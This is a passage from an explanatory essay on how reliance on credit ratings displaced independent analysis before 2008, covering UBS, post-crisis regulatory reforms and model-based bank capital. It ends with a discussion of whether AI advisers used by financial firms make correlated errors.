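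Ratings can also displace evidence that sellers would otherwise provide. *Securitization, Ratings, and Credit Supply* (Daley, Green and Vanasco, 2018) models banks that know more about their loans than investors do. Without ratings, a bank with good loans keeps some of them to signal their quality, even though keeping them is costly. If investors can see an informative rating, the bank keeps less, and if the rating is accurate enough, it may sell everything. Buyers then have a more accurate rating but can no longer learn anything from how much the bank kept.

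The model is about sellers' signals, so it supports the argument about buyers' research only indirectly. The banks that arranged CDOs also held large amounts of them, but mainly the tranches that would lose money last. Keeping those tranches is a much weaker sign of confidence than keeping a share of every loan, so the holdings conflict with the model less than they may seem to.

### Banks that valued their own holdings

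The best comparison between firms comes from the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). The group brought together seven supervisory agencies from France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. It sent a questionnaire to eleven of the largest banks and securities firms and met their senior managers in November 2007. These firms had fared very differently in the early months of the crisis.

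Firms that did better in late 2007 had been skeptical of the agencies' ratings of complex securities. Before the crisis, they had hired or trained staff to assess the underlying assets themselves. A few had models for valuing super senior tranches before the third quarter of 2007, early enough to sell or hedge, and generally avoided large unexpected write-downs on them. When trading dried up, the firms that did better were also more likely to test their estimates by selling a small part of a holding to see what price it fetched. Some watched for disputes with trading partners over the value of similar collateral.

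Firms that did worse generally had no suitable models of their own and sometimes relied "too passively" on rating agencies and pricing services. They kept valuing super senior tranches at or near face value after the mortgages behind them had begun to deteriorate. Because these tranches had little price history, some firms also used the rating to choose the data for their risk calculations, and so assumed that the tranches' prices would be as stable as those of AAA corporate bonds.

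The Senior Supervisors Group noted that these firms already had more sophisticated ways to judge credit risk in other parts of their business, so lack of skill cannot fully explain why they did so little analysis of CDOs. This is the most direct evidence that ratings replaced independent analysis, although the CDO business may also have grown faster than the firms adapted their own methods.

When supervisors judged the firms' practices, they already knew which firms had lost money, so they may have been quicker to find fault with those firms. The firms that valued their own holdings also shared information better and watched their funding more closely, and any of these habits could have protected them. Some had noticed trouble as early as mid-2006, and some used default rates from their consumer lending business to decide how much CDO risk to take. A sample of eleven firms is too small to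 separate these influences.

The comparison also ended before the worst of the crisis. The group's next report, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), concentrated on funding, because the events of 2008 had exposed firms that depended on uninterrupted borrowing. Good analysis of CDOs would not have protected a firm from every funding problem.

### How UBS lost sight of $50 billion of CDOs

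UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, wrote down about $42.8 billion from the start of 2007 to the middle of 2008. In a report to shareholders in April 2008, it blamed over-reliance on credit ratings, along with a culture of maximizing revenue and a poorly balanced pay system, according to Swissinfo's *UBS report details bank's failings*. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the national regulator, then investigated and confirmed the bank's findings in *Subprime Crisis* (2008).

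About half of the losses, $21.7 billion, came from super senior tranches. UBS had retained some of these from CDOs it arranged and bought the rest. The tranches paid too little interest to attract many outside investors, but UBS could borrow cheaply because of its own high credit rating, so it could profit from them if it held enough. Before the crisis it held super senior tranches with a face value of $50 billion.

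The AAA rating led the bank to watch these holdings less closely. UBS measured market risk mainly by value at risk (VaR), which uses past price movements to estimate a loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed. Because UBS gave too much weight to the rating, it treated the super senior tranches as adding nothing to VaR. Its key risk reports therefore left them out, and in the commission's words they "disappeared from the radar screen." A limit on face value would have covered the tranches regardless of their rating, but most of the business lines had no such limit.

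Hedging hid the holdings from senior managers too. UBS reported its positions net of hedges, even when a hedge covered losses only up to 2 to 4 percent of a position's value. A $1 billion position could drop out of the total because of a hedge that would pay at most $20 million to $40 million. If the position lost 30 percent of its value, the bank would still lose at least $260 million.

UBS's internal auditors told a risk committee that a AAA CDO tranche could lose its protection suddenly in a falling market, unlike other AAA debt. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that anyone had followed this up. The risk committee did order a detailed review of the investment bank's positions, but the results came too late. The bank had also considered harsher assumptions for its risk models but rejected them as unrealistic. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*,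 the CDO and mortgage desks were asking for higher risk limits in 2007 while the bank's own analysts were warning about subprime mortgages.

Foote and colleagues wondered why warnings from UBS's mortgage analysts did not reach the people who needed them. The commission's account partly explains this. The analysts' publications contained plenty of evidence that the subprime market was worsening, but the analysts did not expect AAA securities to suffer, so they gave no warning about them. Readers had to work out for themselves that AAA CDO tranches depended on the same BBB mortgage securities that the analysts thought were in danger.

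UBS's own judgments were not always better than the agencies'. The bank mainly used internal ratings for the specialized insurers that protected some of its CDOs, but it still failed to allow for these insurers weakening as the CDOs lost value. Varma, in *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds*, gives another example from the shareholder report. After UBS's own credit staff lowered their rating of Japan, the bank had to reduce its holdings of Japanese government bonds, and around the end of 2002 it began building a portfolio of American asset-backed securities that reached $30 billion by June 2007. UBS expected to be able to sell these securities within a month, but it wrote down $1.99 billion on its liquidity reserves.

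The Swiss regulator found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks to earn bonuses, or that risk staff had seen the danger and ignored it. This favors the view that buyers trusted ratings too much over the view that they wanted inflated ones. However, the regulator's investigation built on UBS's own, which the bank's lawyers and internal auditors had prepared with help from outside law firms, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. A bank that has lost billions has good reason to prefer trust in ratings to recklessness as the explanation. But the report also criticized the bank's pay structure, and the regulator conducted its own interviews.

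### Never done, abandoned or overruled

If a buyer did not base a purchase on its own analysis, it may never have done any, it may have stopped doing it, or its managers may have overruled the staff who did it. Each possibility should leave different evidence.

| Independent analysis was | Yields at issue | Records inside the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Never done | Add nothing to ratings from the start | No models or reports |
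| Abandoned | Predict losses at first, then less over time | Earlier work that stops |
| Done but overruled | Add nothing, because the analysis did not affect purchases | Warnings without any action |

Yields cannot show whether nobody did the analysis or managers ignored it. Either could explain why yields on super senior tranches contained no information. The yields of later CDOs contained less information than those of earlier ones, which looks more like investors abandoning their own analysis. But Mählmann's data track securities rather than buyers, so careful investors may instead have left the market and been replaced by newcomers who had never done any research. Some of the most careful investors, such as John Paulson, used credit default swaps to bet against mortgage securities, so their analysis might not have affected the yields at which new securities were sold.

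Firms' internal records are more useful for telling these cases apart. UBS's failure to examine the AAA tranches individually suggests that the analysis was never done, while the auditors' point and the discarded assumptions look more like cases of managers overruling analysis. The Senior Supervisors Group found both problems at other firms too. The firms that did worse generally lacked valuation models, and at some firms, risk staff struggled to persuade senior managers to take severe stress tests seriously. The group's account contains much less evidence that firms had once valued CDOs carefully and then stopped because ratings were available.

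Without ratings, a bank that had never analyzed CDOs might still not have analyzed them. It might have refused to buy them, like the investor in the example who cannot afford research and stays out of an unrated market. If so, ratings did harm by replacing the bank's caution, even though it had no independent analysis to replace.

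## Would more independent judgments have helped?

Most analysts who formed their own view of mortgage securities before 2008 still expected house prices to keep rising. A second opinion adds little if it contains the same mistake, so the value of more judgments depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

### How much another opinion adds

Suppose n analysts each estimate the losses on a pool of mortgages. Their estimates are right on average and equally accurate, and each has an error variance (the average squared error) of σ². The errors of any two analysts have a correlation of ρ, which here measures how alike the judgments are, not how alike the loans are. If someone averages the n estimates, the average has an error variance of

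[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The term nσ² comes from the analysts' individual errors, and the term with ρ comes from the overlap between each analyst and the n − 1 others. If the errors were independent, averaging m estimates would give a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two results equal and solving for m shows how many independent estimates the n correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

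| Number of estimates | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.11 |

Averaging analysts' estimates cancels only the errors they don't share. If the errors of any two analysts have a correlation of ρ, the average is never more accurate than the average of 1/ρ independent estimates, no matter how many analysts there are. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred estimates is about as accurate as averaging two independent ones.

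The correlation between the three agencies' errors, ρ, is hard to measure. Benmelech and Dlugosz's figure of at least 0.96 is the correlation between two agencies' ratings, not their errors, but it does limit how much a second rating could have added. If two sets of ratings vary equally and have a correlation of 0.96, only 4 percent of the variance in each set is specific to that agency. Averaging three agencies' ratings would cut this part to 1.3 percent. It would not reduce a mistake about house prices that all three made, because that mistake would be in the other 96 percent. The agencies used similar models and the same short history of subprime lending, so ρ was probably high. If it was 0.9, three ratings were equivalent to 1.07 independent ones.

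Adding a less accurate but independent judge can help more than adding another good one whose errors are similar. If an agency's estimate has an error variance of 1, averaging it with the estimate of an equally accurate agency, at a correlation of 0.9, lowers the variance only to 0.95. Averaging it with the estimate of an independent analyst whose error variance is twice as large lowers it to 0.75. John Paulson, who had never traded mortgages, was an outsider of this sort, but investors could not easily have told him apart from outsiders who were wrong.

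The formula assumes that estimates are right on average, but analysts with the same incentive may all err in the same direction. If each of them understates losses by a quarter, so does their average, even if their remaining errors are independent. The formula also assumes that someone pools the estimates, but buyers of mortgage securities mostly acted separately. As in the example of the 101 institutions, some of them would have avoided the bad securities if their errors had been independent. Fewer would have done so if they had also shared a bias.

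### Taking ratings out of the rules

After the crisis, governments tried to make institutions rely less on ratings. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required every federal agency to replace the references to credit ratings in its regulations with a standard of creditworthiness that it considered appropriate. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from the major economies, issued similar principles in October 2010, calling on authorities to remove or replace references to ratings wherever possible and on banks and investors to make their own credit assessments. One aim was to prevent the wave of sales that a downgrade can set off when many rules use the same cutoff.

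American bank supervisors went furthest. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told banks to establish for themselves that a borrower was unlikely to default, and to analyze large, complex or weak securities more thoroughly. Banks could still consult ratings and buy outside analysis, but they had to consider and document other evidence and make the final decision themselves. This is close to what Comptroller O'Connor had wanted in 1936. The credit union supervisor gave similar advice and suggested other sources, such as market prices, default statistics and credit research.

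*What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) argues that these supervisors are the exception and that the reforms as a whole failed. Federal laws on financing highways and water projects still required investment-grade ratings, and regulators kept writing ratings into new rules. In 2016, for example, the Federal Communications Commission adopted a cutoff of BBB− for certain letters of credit. The SEC did remove its requirement that 97 percent of a money market fund's securities be rated in the top short-term category. The fund's board now had to judge whether a security carried "minimal credit risks," but the fund still had to disclose ratings in some circumstances.

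Section 939A could not change state or foreign law. The Basel Committee at first planned to rely less on ratings and criticized their "hard-wiring" into regulations, as Inside Mortgage Finance's *Basel Committee Suggests Reduced Reliance on Credit Ratings for Bank Capital Requirements* reported. By October 2015 it was preparing to keep them, which Inside Mortgage Finance's *Basel Likely to Allow for Use of Credit Ratings to Gauge Risk* (2015) called an "about face." The final 2017 agreement let countries keep using ratings if their laws allowed it.

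Partnoy's most important evidence is that investors wrote ratings into their own policies. Los Angeles County set minimum ratings for several types of investment in 2016. In late 2015 CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, added a rule that its external ratings had to come from Moody's, S&P or Fitch. Partnoy calls such reliance "sticky" because investors who have organized their work around a measure find it hard to stop using it. The agencies prospered after Dodd-Frank became law in July 2010. By January 2017, Moody's shares had risen by about 355 percent, compared with 112 percent for the S&P 500.

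Partnoy's theory that ratings are valuable mainly as a regulatory license does not easily explain this persistence, since removing the license should have reduced demand. One possible explanation is habit. Another is that relying on a common source protects its users from blame. *Ruined in a Conventional Way* (Matthews 2009) opens with John Maynard Keynes's remark that a "sound" banker is one who is ruined "along with his fellows so that no one can really blame him." A third explanation is that investors find ratings useful. Partnoy rejects this, saying that ratings have little or no informational value. He cites research that found downgrades less informative after Dodd-Frank, but they could still have carried some information. A reform of insurance regulation allows a more direct test because it lets us compare ratings with a substitute.

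### What happened when insurers stopped using ratings

The capital that American insurers had to hold against each bond depended on its rating. By the middle of 2009, the agencies had downgraded to junk nearly 70 percent of the mortgage securities they had originally rated AAA, and often expected losses 20 times as high as their first estimates, according to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2024), which coordinates the state regulators. Insurers were suddenly short of capital. They asked the NAIC for "an internal [ratings] upgrade," one of its officials recalls in Asset Securitization Report's *No Ratings?*, but the NAIC refused and quickly built a different system.

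Under the new system, the NAIC paid outside firms to estimate losses. Twenty firms bid to assess about 18,000 RMBS, and the NAIC chose Pimco, a large bond investor. A year later it hired another, BlackRock, to assess securities backed by commercial mortgages (CMBS). Each firm projected the losses on a security under five scenarios for the economy and property prices, then weighted them by probability to get an expected loss. Because the regulator paid the firms, sellers could no longer shop for a lenient opinion.

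In *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, Becker and Opp (2013) tested whether the commissioned estimates were better predictors than ratings. Among RMBS, an estimate one standard deviation worse was associated with a default rate 9 percentage points higher over the next three years, compared with 26 points for a rating one standard deviation worse. This comparison favors ratings because it counted a security as defaulted if its rating fell to CCC or below. When Becker and Opp instead used the losses securities had suffered by 2012, the estimates did better and ratings had no significant predictive power. They suspect that the estimates mostly reflected losses that had already happened, with few further losses expected.

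On this evidence, the substitute was not clearly better than ratings, but it contained different information. In the default test, the economists' forecasts were better when they used both the estimates and the ratings than when they used either alone, and for RMBS, adding the market price improved the forecast further. This result directly supports using several kinds of judgment. It also counts against the strongest form of Partnoy's claim, although the test's definition of default weakens the result as evidence for ratings.

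The reform did not take advantage of this. Under the old rules, the capital an insurer had to hold against a security depended on the lower of two ratings, or the middle of three. Under the new rules, it depended on a single firm's estimate, which applied to every insurer that held the security. The regulators had removed a conflict of interest but increased the reliance on one source.

They had also changed the formula. Simplified, the requirement became

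capital = value in the insurer's accounts − (face value − expected loss)

A bond with a face value of $100 and a 5 percent chance of paying nothing has an expected loss of $5. An insurer that carries the bond at $100 needs about $5 of capital. One that carries it at $95 needs almost none, although it could still lose all $95. The NAIC argued that the second insurer had already recorded the $5 loss in its accounts and should not also have to hold capital against it.

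Becker and Opp object that capital should protect against losses worse than expected. Covering only the expected loss is enough if an insurer holds a great many independent risks, since good and bad results then cancel out. But mortgage securities depend on the same economy, so their losses are correlated. The effective-number formula applies here too, with ρ as the correlation between the bonds' losses. A hundred bonds with a correlation of 0.5 are about as diversified as two independent bonds.

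Under the new system, insurers needed $3.73 billion in capital for their RMBS and CMBS by 2012, whereas the old rules would have required $19.36 billion. This was partly because Pimco valued RMBS on average about 15 cents per dollar of face value above market prices. The economists found no sign that Pimco or BlackRock had skewed estimates to profit from their own trading, though both gave slightly higher values to securities that insurers held. Market prices were depressed at the time and later recovered strongly, so a value above the market price was not necessarily wrong.

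Insurers then took more risk where the rules had changed. The investment-grade share of the new CMBS they bought fell from 92.5 percent in the two years before the reform to 47.0 percent in the two years after. For corporate bonds, which the reform did not affect, the share fell only from 91.3 to 89.1 percent. Insurers with less capital to spare shifted most strongly toward riskier CMBS, and Efing found a similar pattern among German banks.

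Lower capital requirements also had a benefit. Hanley and Nikolova (2021) found in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations* that insurers became less likely to sell distressed mortgage securities, so the reform probably reduced the forced sales that had made the crisis worse. In *Paper Spotlight*, a summary of their study, Ellul puts the capital savings at $17.6 billion and notes that the insurers whose portfolios had done worst in the crisis were more likely to buy low-rated assets. The effects lasted, and by 2015 mortgage securities made up 40 percent of the high-yield assets in insurers' bond portfolios, mainly because insurers had kept poorly rated securities they already owned (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2020, *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*).

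### What happened when banks used their own models

Insurance regulators replaced one shared source with another. Basel II came closer to independent analysis by letting large banks calculate their capital requirements with their own risk models. Some banks had more than a hundred. Each bank estimated the probability that a borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement.

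In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied what German banks did with this freedom after 2007. Supervisors had to approve the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new system and others under the old one, where its estimates did not affect capital. The economists could therefore compare estimates for the same company in the same year from two banks, only one of which could hold less capital by making a lower estimate. Both banks were predicting the same event, so their estimates should not have differed systematically.

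Banks' estimates of default rates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they determined capital requirements than when they did not. This reduced the capital required for a loan to a typical company by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. The understatement was largest where it benefited the bank most, such as at banks short of capital. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion in capital for these loans, 76 percent more than they held.

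Unexpected defaults in the recession cannot easily explain the gap, because estimates that did not affect capital had no such bias. The banks also charged similar or higher interest rates on the loans whose risk they underestimated than on comparable loans under the old system. Someone at the bank evidently knew that these borrowers were risky, and the bank used that knowledge to set interest rates but not to produce the risk estimates it reported to its supervisor.

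When a loan moved to the new system, its estimate did not change significantly, so staff do not seem to have simply lowered existing estimates. The error was larger for loans that banks made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop working once people are rewarded for a particular result. A model may have predicted defaults well among old borrowers but badly among new ones, whom the bank chose partly because the model made them look safe. Issuers had done something similar when they designed CDOs to suit the agencies' models.

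The German results are the clearest evidence that separate models don't necessarily give independent judgments. These banks had their own staff, data and methods, but they all gained from low estimates, so they erred in the same direction and pooling their estimates would not have helped. The banks do seem to have been able to judge risk, since the interest rates they charged reflected it. If their estimates had not affected their capital requirements, those estimates might have been a useful check on the agencies. A supervisor could also have used the interest rates to detect which estimates were too low. However, the study covers loans to German companies, and banks may have known these borrowers much better than they knew the American homeowners behind a CDO.

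### The case for a common rating

Independent analysis is also expensive. In the earlier example of an investor deciding whether to do research, studying one security cost $50,000. If 200 institutions each study the same security, they spend $10 million. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 studies are worth 1.99 independent ones, but the first ten would have been worth 1.82. The other 190 cost $9.5 million and add very little information to the market. An agency can do the work once, and other buyers can use the result for free. On this argument, a few different sources are better than either one source or hundreds of similar ones.

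A common rating may also help investors coordinate. *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms* (Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits, 2006) argues that what investors believe about a company can affect how it behaves, so more than one outcome is possible. A rating gives everyone a "focal point," a shared expectation that settles which outcome occurs.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a company borrows $100 and can choose between two projects. The safe one returns $130 for certain, while the risky one has an 80 percent chance of returning $135 and otherwise returns nothing. Lenders only want to break even on average, so they ask for $100 back if they expect the safe project and $125 if they expect the risky one.

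| What lenders expect | Repayment they ask for | Company's average profit, safe project | Company's average profit, risky project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | $100 | $30 | $28 |
| Risky project | $125 | $5 | $8 |

If lenders expect the company to be careful, being careful is its most profitable choice. If they expect it to gamble, they demand a higher repayment, which makes gambling more profitable. Either expectation comes true, but the safe project is worth $130 and the risky one only $108 on average. A good rating that enough lenders follow can lead the company to choose the safe project. Boot and colleagues see credit watch procedures, in which an agency announces that it may change a rating, as part of an implicit contract between the agency and the company. The announcement gives the company a chance to act before the agency decides.

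Even if two hundred private assessments were more accurate than a shared rating, lenders could not use them to learn what other lenders expect, which they also need to know. This may be partly why investors such as CalPERS kept ratings in their policies even though no federal rule required it.

The argument suits companies much better than mortgage securities, because a company can change its plans in response to a rating, while the loans in a mortgage pool have already been made. Coordination can also do harm, as it did when all three agencies downgraded AIG on the same day. Lenders who are reassured by a shared signal in good years can all withdraw together when it worsens.

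### Private ratings and the agencies' position since the reforms

The three agencies have remained dominant. According to the SEC's annual reports for the early 2020s, they accounted for more than 90% of outstanding ratings, and the European Securities and Markets Authority found a similar concentration in the agencies' revenue in the European Union.

The main change has come in private ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer and selected investors. American life insurers use them to determine how much capital they must hold against private debt, and smaller agencies issue many of them. In 2021, regulators replaced the six capital classes for insurers' bonds with a finer scale that was supposed to match capital to risk more closely. Insurers whose portfolios fared worst under the new scale then bought more privately rated debt.

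More agencies could mean more independent judgments, but only if the seller does not choose among them. In the earlier example of ratings shopping, the highest of three honest ratings was too high about 70 percent of the time, and with ten agencies the figure rises to 98 percent. When a rating is private, outsiders also cannot compare it with other opinions or easily check whether it proved accurate, so they would have little chance to notice if overstated ratings made insurers look safer than they are.

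The NAIC proposed letting regulators overrule an agency's rating of a security that an insurer held. *Concerns Linger on NAIC's Credit Rating Proposal* (Ivey, 2023) reported that NAIC members were defending the plan against critics in September 2023. *NAIC Proposal on Credit Rating Alteration Stalls* (Ivey, 2024) reported that a task force had recommended a version for adoption, but the NAIC did not move forward with it at its August 2024 meeting. Such a power would add a judgment from someone the seller neither chooses nor pays, but it would also give the final word to regulators who responded to bad ratings in 2009 by adopting a system that required far less capital.

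## Do AI advisers err together, and do their users keep checking?

A shared AI adviser could cause a failure like that of credit ratings before 2008 only if many institutions received the same wrong advice and few caught the error. Researchers can test the first condition by giving different models the same questions. The second is harder to test because it depends on what people inside each institution do with the answers.

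### How concentrated is AI use?

European and British officials have warned about both conditions. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) wrote *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the whole financial system in the European Union. The paper ranks eleven features of AI that could worsen such risks. The difficulty of monitoring AI comes first, followed by dependence on a few providers, the use of similar models, and excessive trust. All four rank above false information and malicious use, though the order reflects the economists' judgment rather than a measurement.

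Mills (2026), an executive director of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, wrote *The Mills Review* at the request of its board, drawing on 140 written submissions. He warned that firms could come to depend on a few suppliers for essential work. He also reported that only the very largest firms had been able to access Mythos, a powerful recent model, and afford to test their systems against it. According to a survey cited in CNA's report on the review, 81 percent of financial firms worldwide were adopting AI at some level, and 40 percent had reached a more advanced stage.

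European Central Bank (ECB) research published on 18 November 2026 found that institutions could share risks even if they used the same technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). About 20 percent of EU businesses used some form of AI in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year. By comparison, nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, ECB president Christine Lagarde said in a speech covered in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*.

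These figures measure how many firms use AI, not how many rely on the same model. If nine in ten banks use AI, they could all use one model or each use a different one, and they could use it to summarize documents or to decide who gets a loan. The SEC can count what share of outstanding ratings comes from the three agencies. A similar count for AI would have to show which model each firm uses, for which decisions, and how much weight its advice gets. It would also have to trace products from specialist vendors back to the models they run on. Mills warns that regulators may see little of this concentration until something goes wrong, and the ECB researchers call for better data.

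### A shared outage and a shared wrong judgment

Mills lists two separate dangers of concentration. When many firms depend on one provider, an outage or security breach can stop them all from working. Firms that use similar models to approve loans, set prices or recommend investments can also all make the same bad decision while everything appears to work normally.

In June 2026, Europe experienced something like the first. A US export-control directive covering two advanced models led their provider to suspend access, abruptly cutting off European users, as Lagarde described in her speech. The provider restored one model within weeks, but only organizations vetted by the US government could use the other. Shared suppliers also cause problems unrelated to AI models. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports an ECB estimate that around a fifth of cyber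 incidents at euro zone banks began at outside providers.

An outage is obvious, so firms can react at once, and a second provider is a good remedy. The backup model doesn't need to judge differently from the first, and switching is easier if it gives nearly the same answers. But such a backup is useless against a shared wrong judgment, which was the failure before 2008. A second rating didn't help when it came from an agency with the same assumptions about house prices. By contrast, if Moody's had stopped publishing for a month in 2005, banks would have noticed immediately and might have bought fewer mortgage securities.

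### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture, in which all the decision-makers in a field use the same algorithm, can make decisions worse on average even when nothing unusual happens. Warnings about monoculture usually concern rare disasters, though. On this view, a more accurate algorithm improves decisions in normal times, and the danger comes when conditions change. For example, the paper quotes two legal scholars who compared the credit assessment methods that failed in the financial crisis to a crop that a single pest can destroy.

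Suppose two companies each want to hire one person from a large pool that contains only two strong applicants. Each company ranks the pool. They then hire in random order, and the company that goes second takes its next choice if its favorite has gone. When a company's own staff rank the applicants, their first choice is strong 70 percent of the time and their second choice 10 percent. For an algorithm available to both companies, the figures are 90 and 25 percent. A strong first choice is equally likely to be either strong applicant. Separate rankings err independently and never put the same weak applicant first.

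| Chance of hiring a strong applicant | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own staff | 59.0% | 55.8% |
| Company uses the algorithm | 78.2% | 57.5% |

Each company does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 57.5 percent chance of hiring a strong applicant, lower than the 59 percent chance it would have had if both had kept using their own staff.

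The loss comes from the company that hires second. If the two companies rank candidates independently, the second company's first choice is often still available, and first choices are usually good, but if both use the algorithm, the second company always gets the algorithm's second choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone's journey because every driver has good reason to take it.

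Their theorem requires two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The company that hires second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both companies would adopt even though doing so leaves them jointly worse off.

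The theorem doesn't show that the harm is large or common. If the algorithm's second choice in the example were strong 30 percent of the time instead of 25, the companies would make 120 strong hires per 100 pairs, and sharing the algorithm would improve their hiring. The harm also depends on competition for a limited number of good candidates, as when banks compete for the same few reliable borrowers. The ratings episode does not illustrate this harm, because issuers could create more AAA mortgage securities and buyers mostly did not have to compete for a fixed supply. A shared algorithm could also shut the same applicant out everywhere, though philosophers disagree about how serious a wrong that is.

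### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that every company using the algorithm gets the same ranking. But institutions can choose among language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If these models made different mistakes, institutions that chose different ones would regain much of the independence they lose by sharing one.

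A 2025 study by Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models both answered incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Some of the extra agreement may be harmless, because when the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing a mistake. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes the Kim study and another from 2025, in which Goel and colleagues found that agreement rises as models become more capable.

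Models whose errors are more correlated can also be wrong together less often, if each model is more accurate. Suppose two weak models each get 30 percent of questions wrong, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. The formula for two loans defaulting together implies that both are wrong on 13.2 percent of questions. If two better models each get 10 percent wrong, with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on only 6.4 percent. But a second opinion is less useful with the better models, because when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 64 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the weak models.

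In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested models on forecasts, which are closer than exam questions to what a bank wants from an adviser. Spiro asked three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of each event in 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. Spiro gave each model only the question and some background. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

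The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. By the effective-number formula, this makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones, slightly below Spiro's figure of 1.3. All three overestimated how likely events were to happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias. Some models' training data probably included the answers, since the questions dated back to 2019. Spiro therefore repeated the test without the 27 percent of questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the correlation was 0.78.

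However, this way of measuring errors overstates how much the models' judgments had in common. For example, two forecasters might estimate the chances of the same events, each of which has a 50 percent chance of happening. If each forecaster independently misjudges every chance by 20 percentage points, up or down at random, their errors as Spiro measures them will still have a correlation of 0.86, because neither can foresee the outcomes.

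We can use the Metaculus crowd's forecasts to correct roughly for bad luck. The crowd's Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.084, while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. If we treat all of the crowd's remaining error as bad luck, the correlation between the models' other errors falls to between 0.5 and 0.6. Three models would then be worth about 1.4 or 1.5 independent ones. The models' errors are still substantially correlated, but part of the reason may be that none of them had access to the news available to the crowd. Advisers that can search for current information might agree less, or they might agree more if they all found the same articles.

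### Would more providers help?

Ross and colleagues argue that buying from more companies would not solve the problem. They gave seven language models 64 imaginary trading situations that varied a stock's recent price movements, its volatility, analysts' opinions, and the gap between its price and its true value, and averaged five answers from each model per situation. After estimating how strongly each model traded to close the gap, they subtracted that part and measured how similar the remaining behavior was in each of the 21 pairs of models.

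The remaining behavior was more alike in pairs of more capable models. Differences in capability and whether the two models shared a provider together explained 48 or 58 percent of the variation between pairs, depending on the capability score used. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference. The variance of a single model's remaining behavior was 0.021, and averaging any number of such models could not reduce it below 0.010. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers "does not address the dominant driver."

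The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them form 21 pairs, of which only three share a provider. A test based on three pairs could easily miss a large effect. The 21 pairs also provide less information than 21 independent observations, because each model appears in six of them. Most of the models were small and inexpensive, so the results provide little evidence about the most powerful systems.

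The remaining behavior was not necessarily mistaken either. Two good models might both react sensibly to an analyst's warning, which would count as correlated behavior. A weak model that reacts erratically will not correlate strongly with anything. Some of the apparent effect of capability may therefore come from better models being more consistent.

An appendix to the paper is more favorable to using several providers. It divides the remaining behavior into one part shared within a family of models, one part shared by all models in the same environment, and one part unique to each model. If these account for 30, 30 and 40 percent of the variance, two models from the same family have a correlation of 0.6, and two from different families have a correlation of 0.3. Mixing families removes only the correlation caused by the first part. In the paper's simulated market, much of the part shared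 by all models came from the traders' identical starting portfolios, which made them run out of cash or stock at similar times. Changing providers could not have fixed that, but giving the traders different starting portfolios might have.

Kim and colleagues (2025) attributed much of the agreement between models to shared architectures, which suggests that the choice of model matters. On present evidence, a bank that adds a second provider probably gets somewhat more independent advice, but much less than two fully independent advisers would give.

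### What happened in simulated markets

Ross and colleagues next let language models trade a single stock for 100 rounds. The stock's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the rounds, and fell to $90 after two thirds. The other traders bought and sold at random. Each simulation used only one kind of model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

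The price followed the stock's true value more closely when more of the traders were language models. When every trader was a model, the average gap between price and value was about $1.33 with Gemini, $1.69 with Haiku and $2.10 with Sonnet. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded most cautiously. Correlated behavior helped here because the models received a roughly accurate signal of the stock's value and together pushed the price toward that value.

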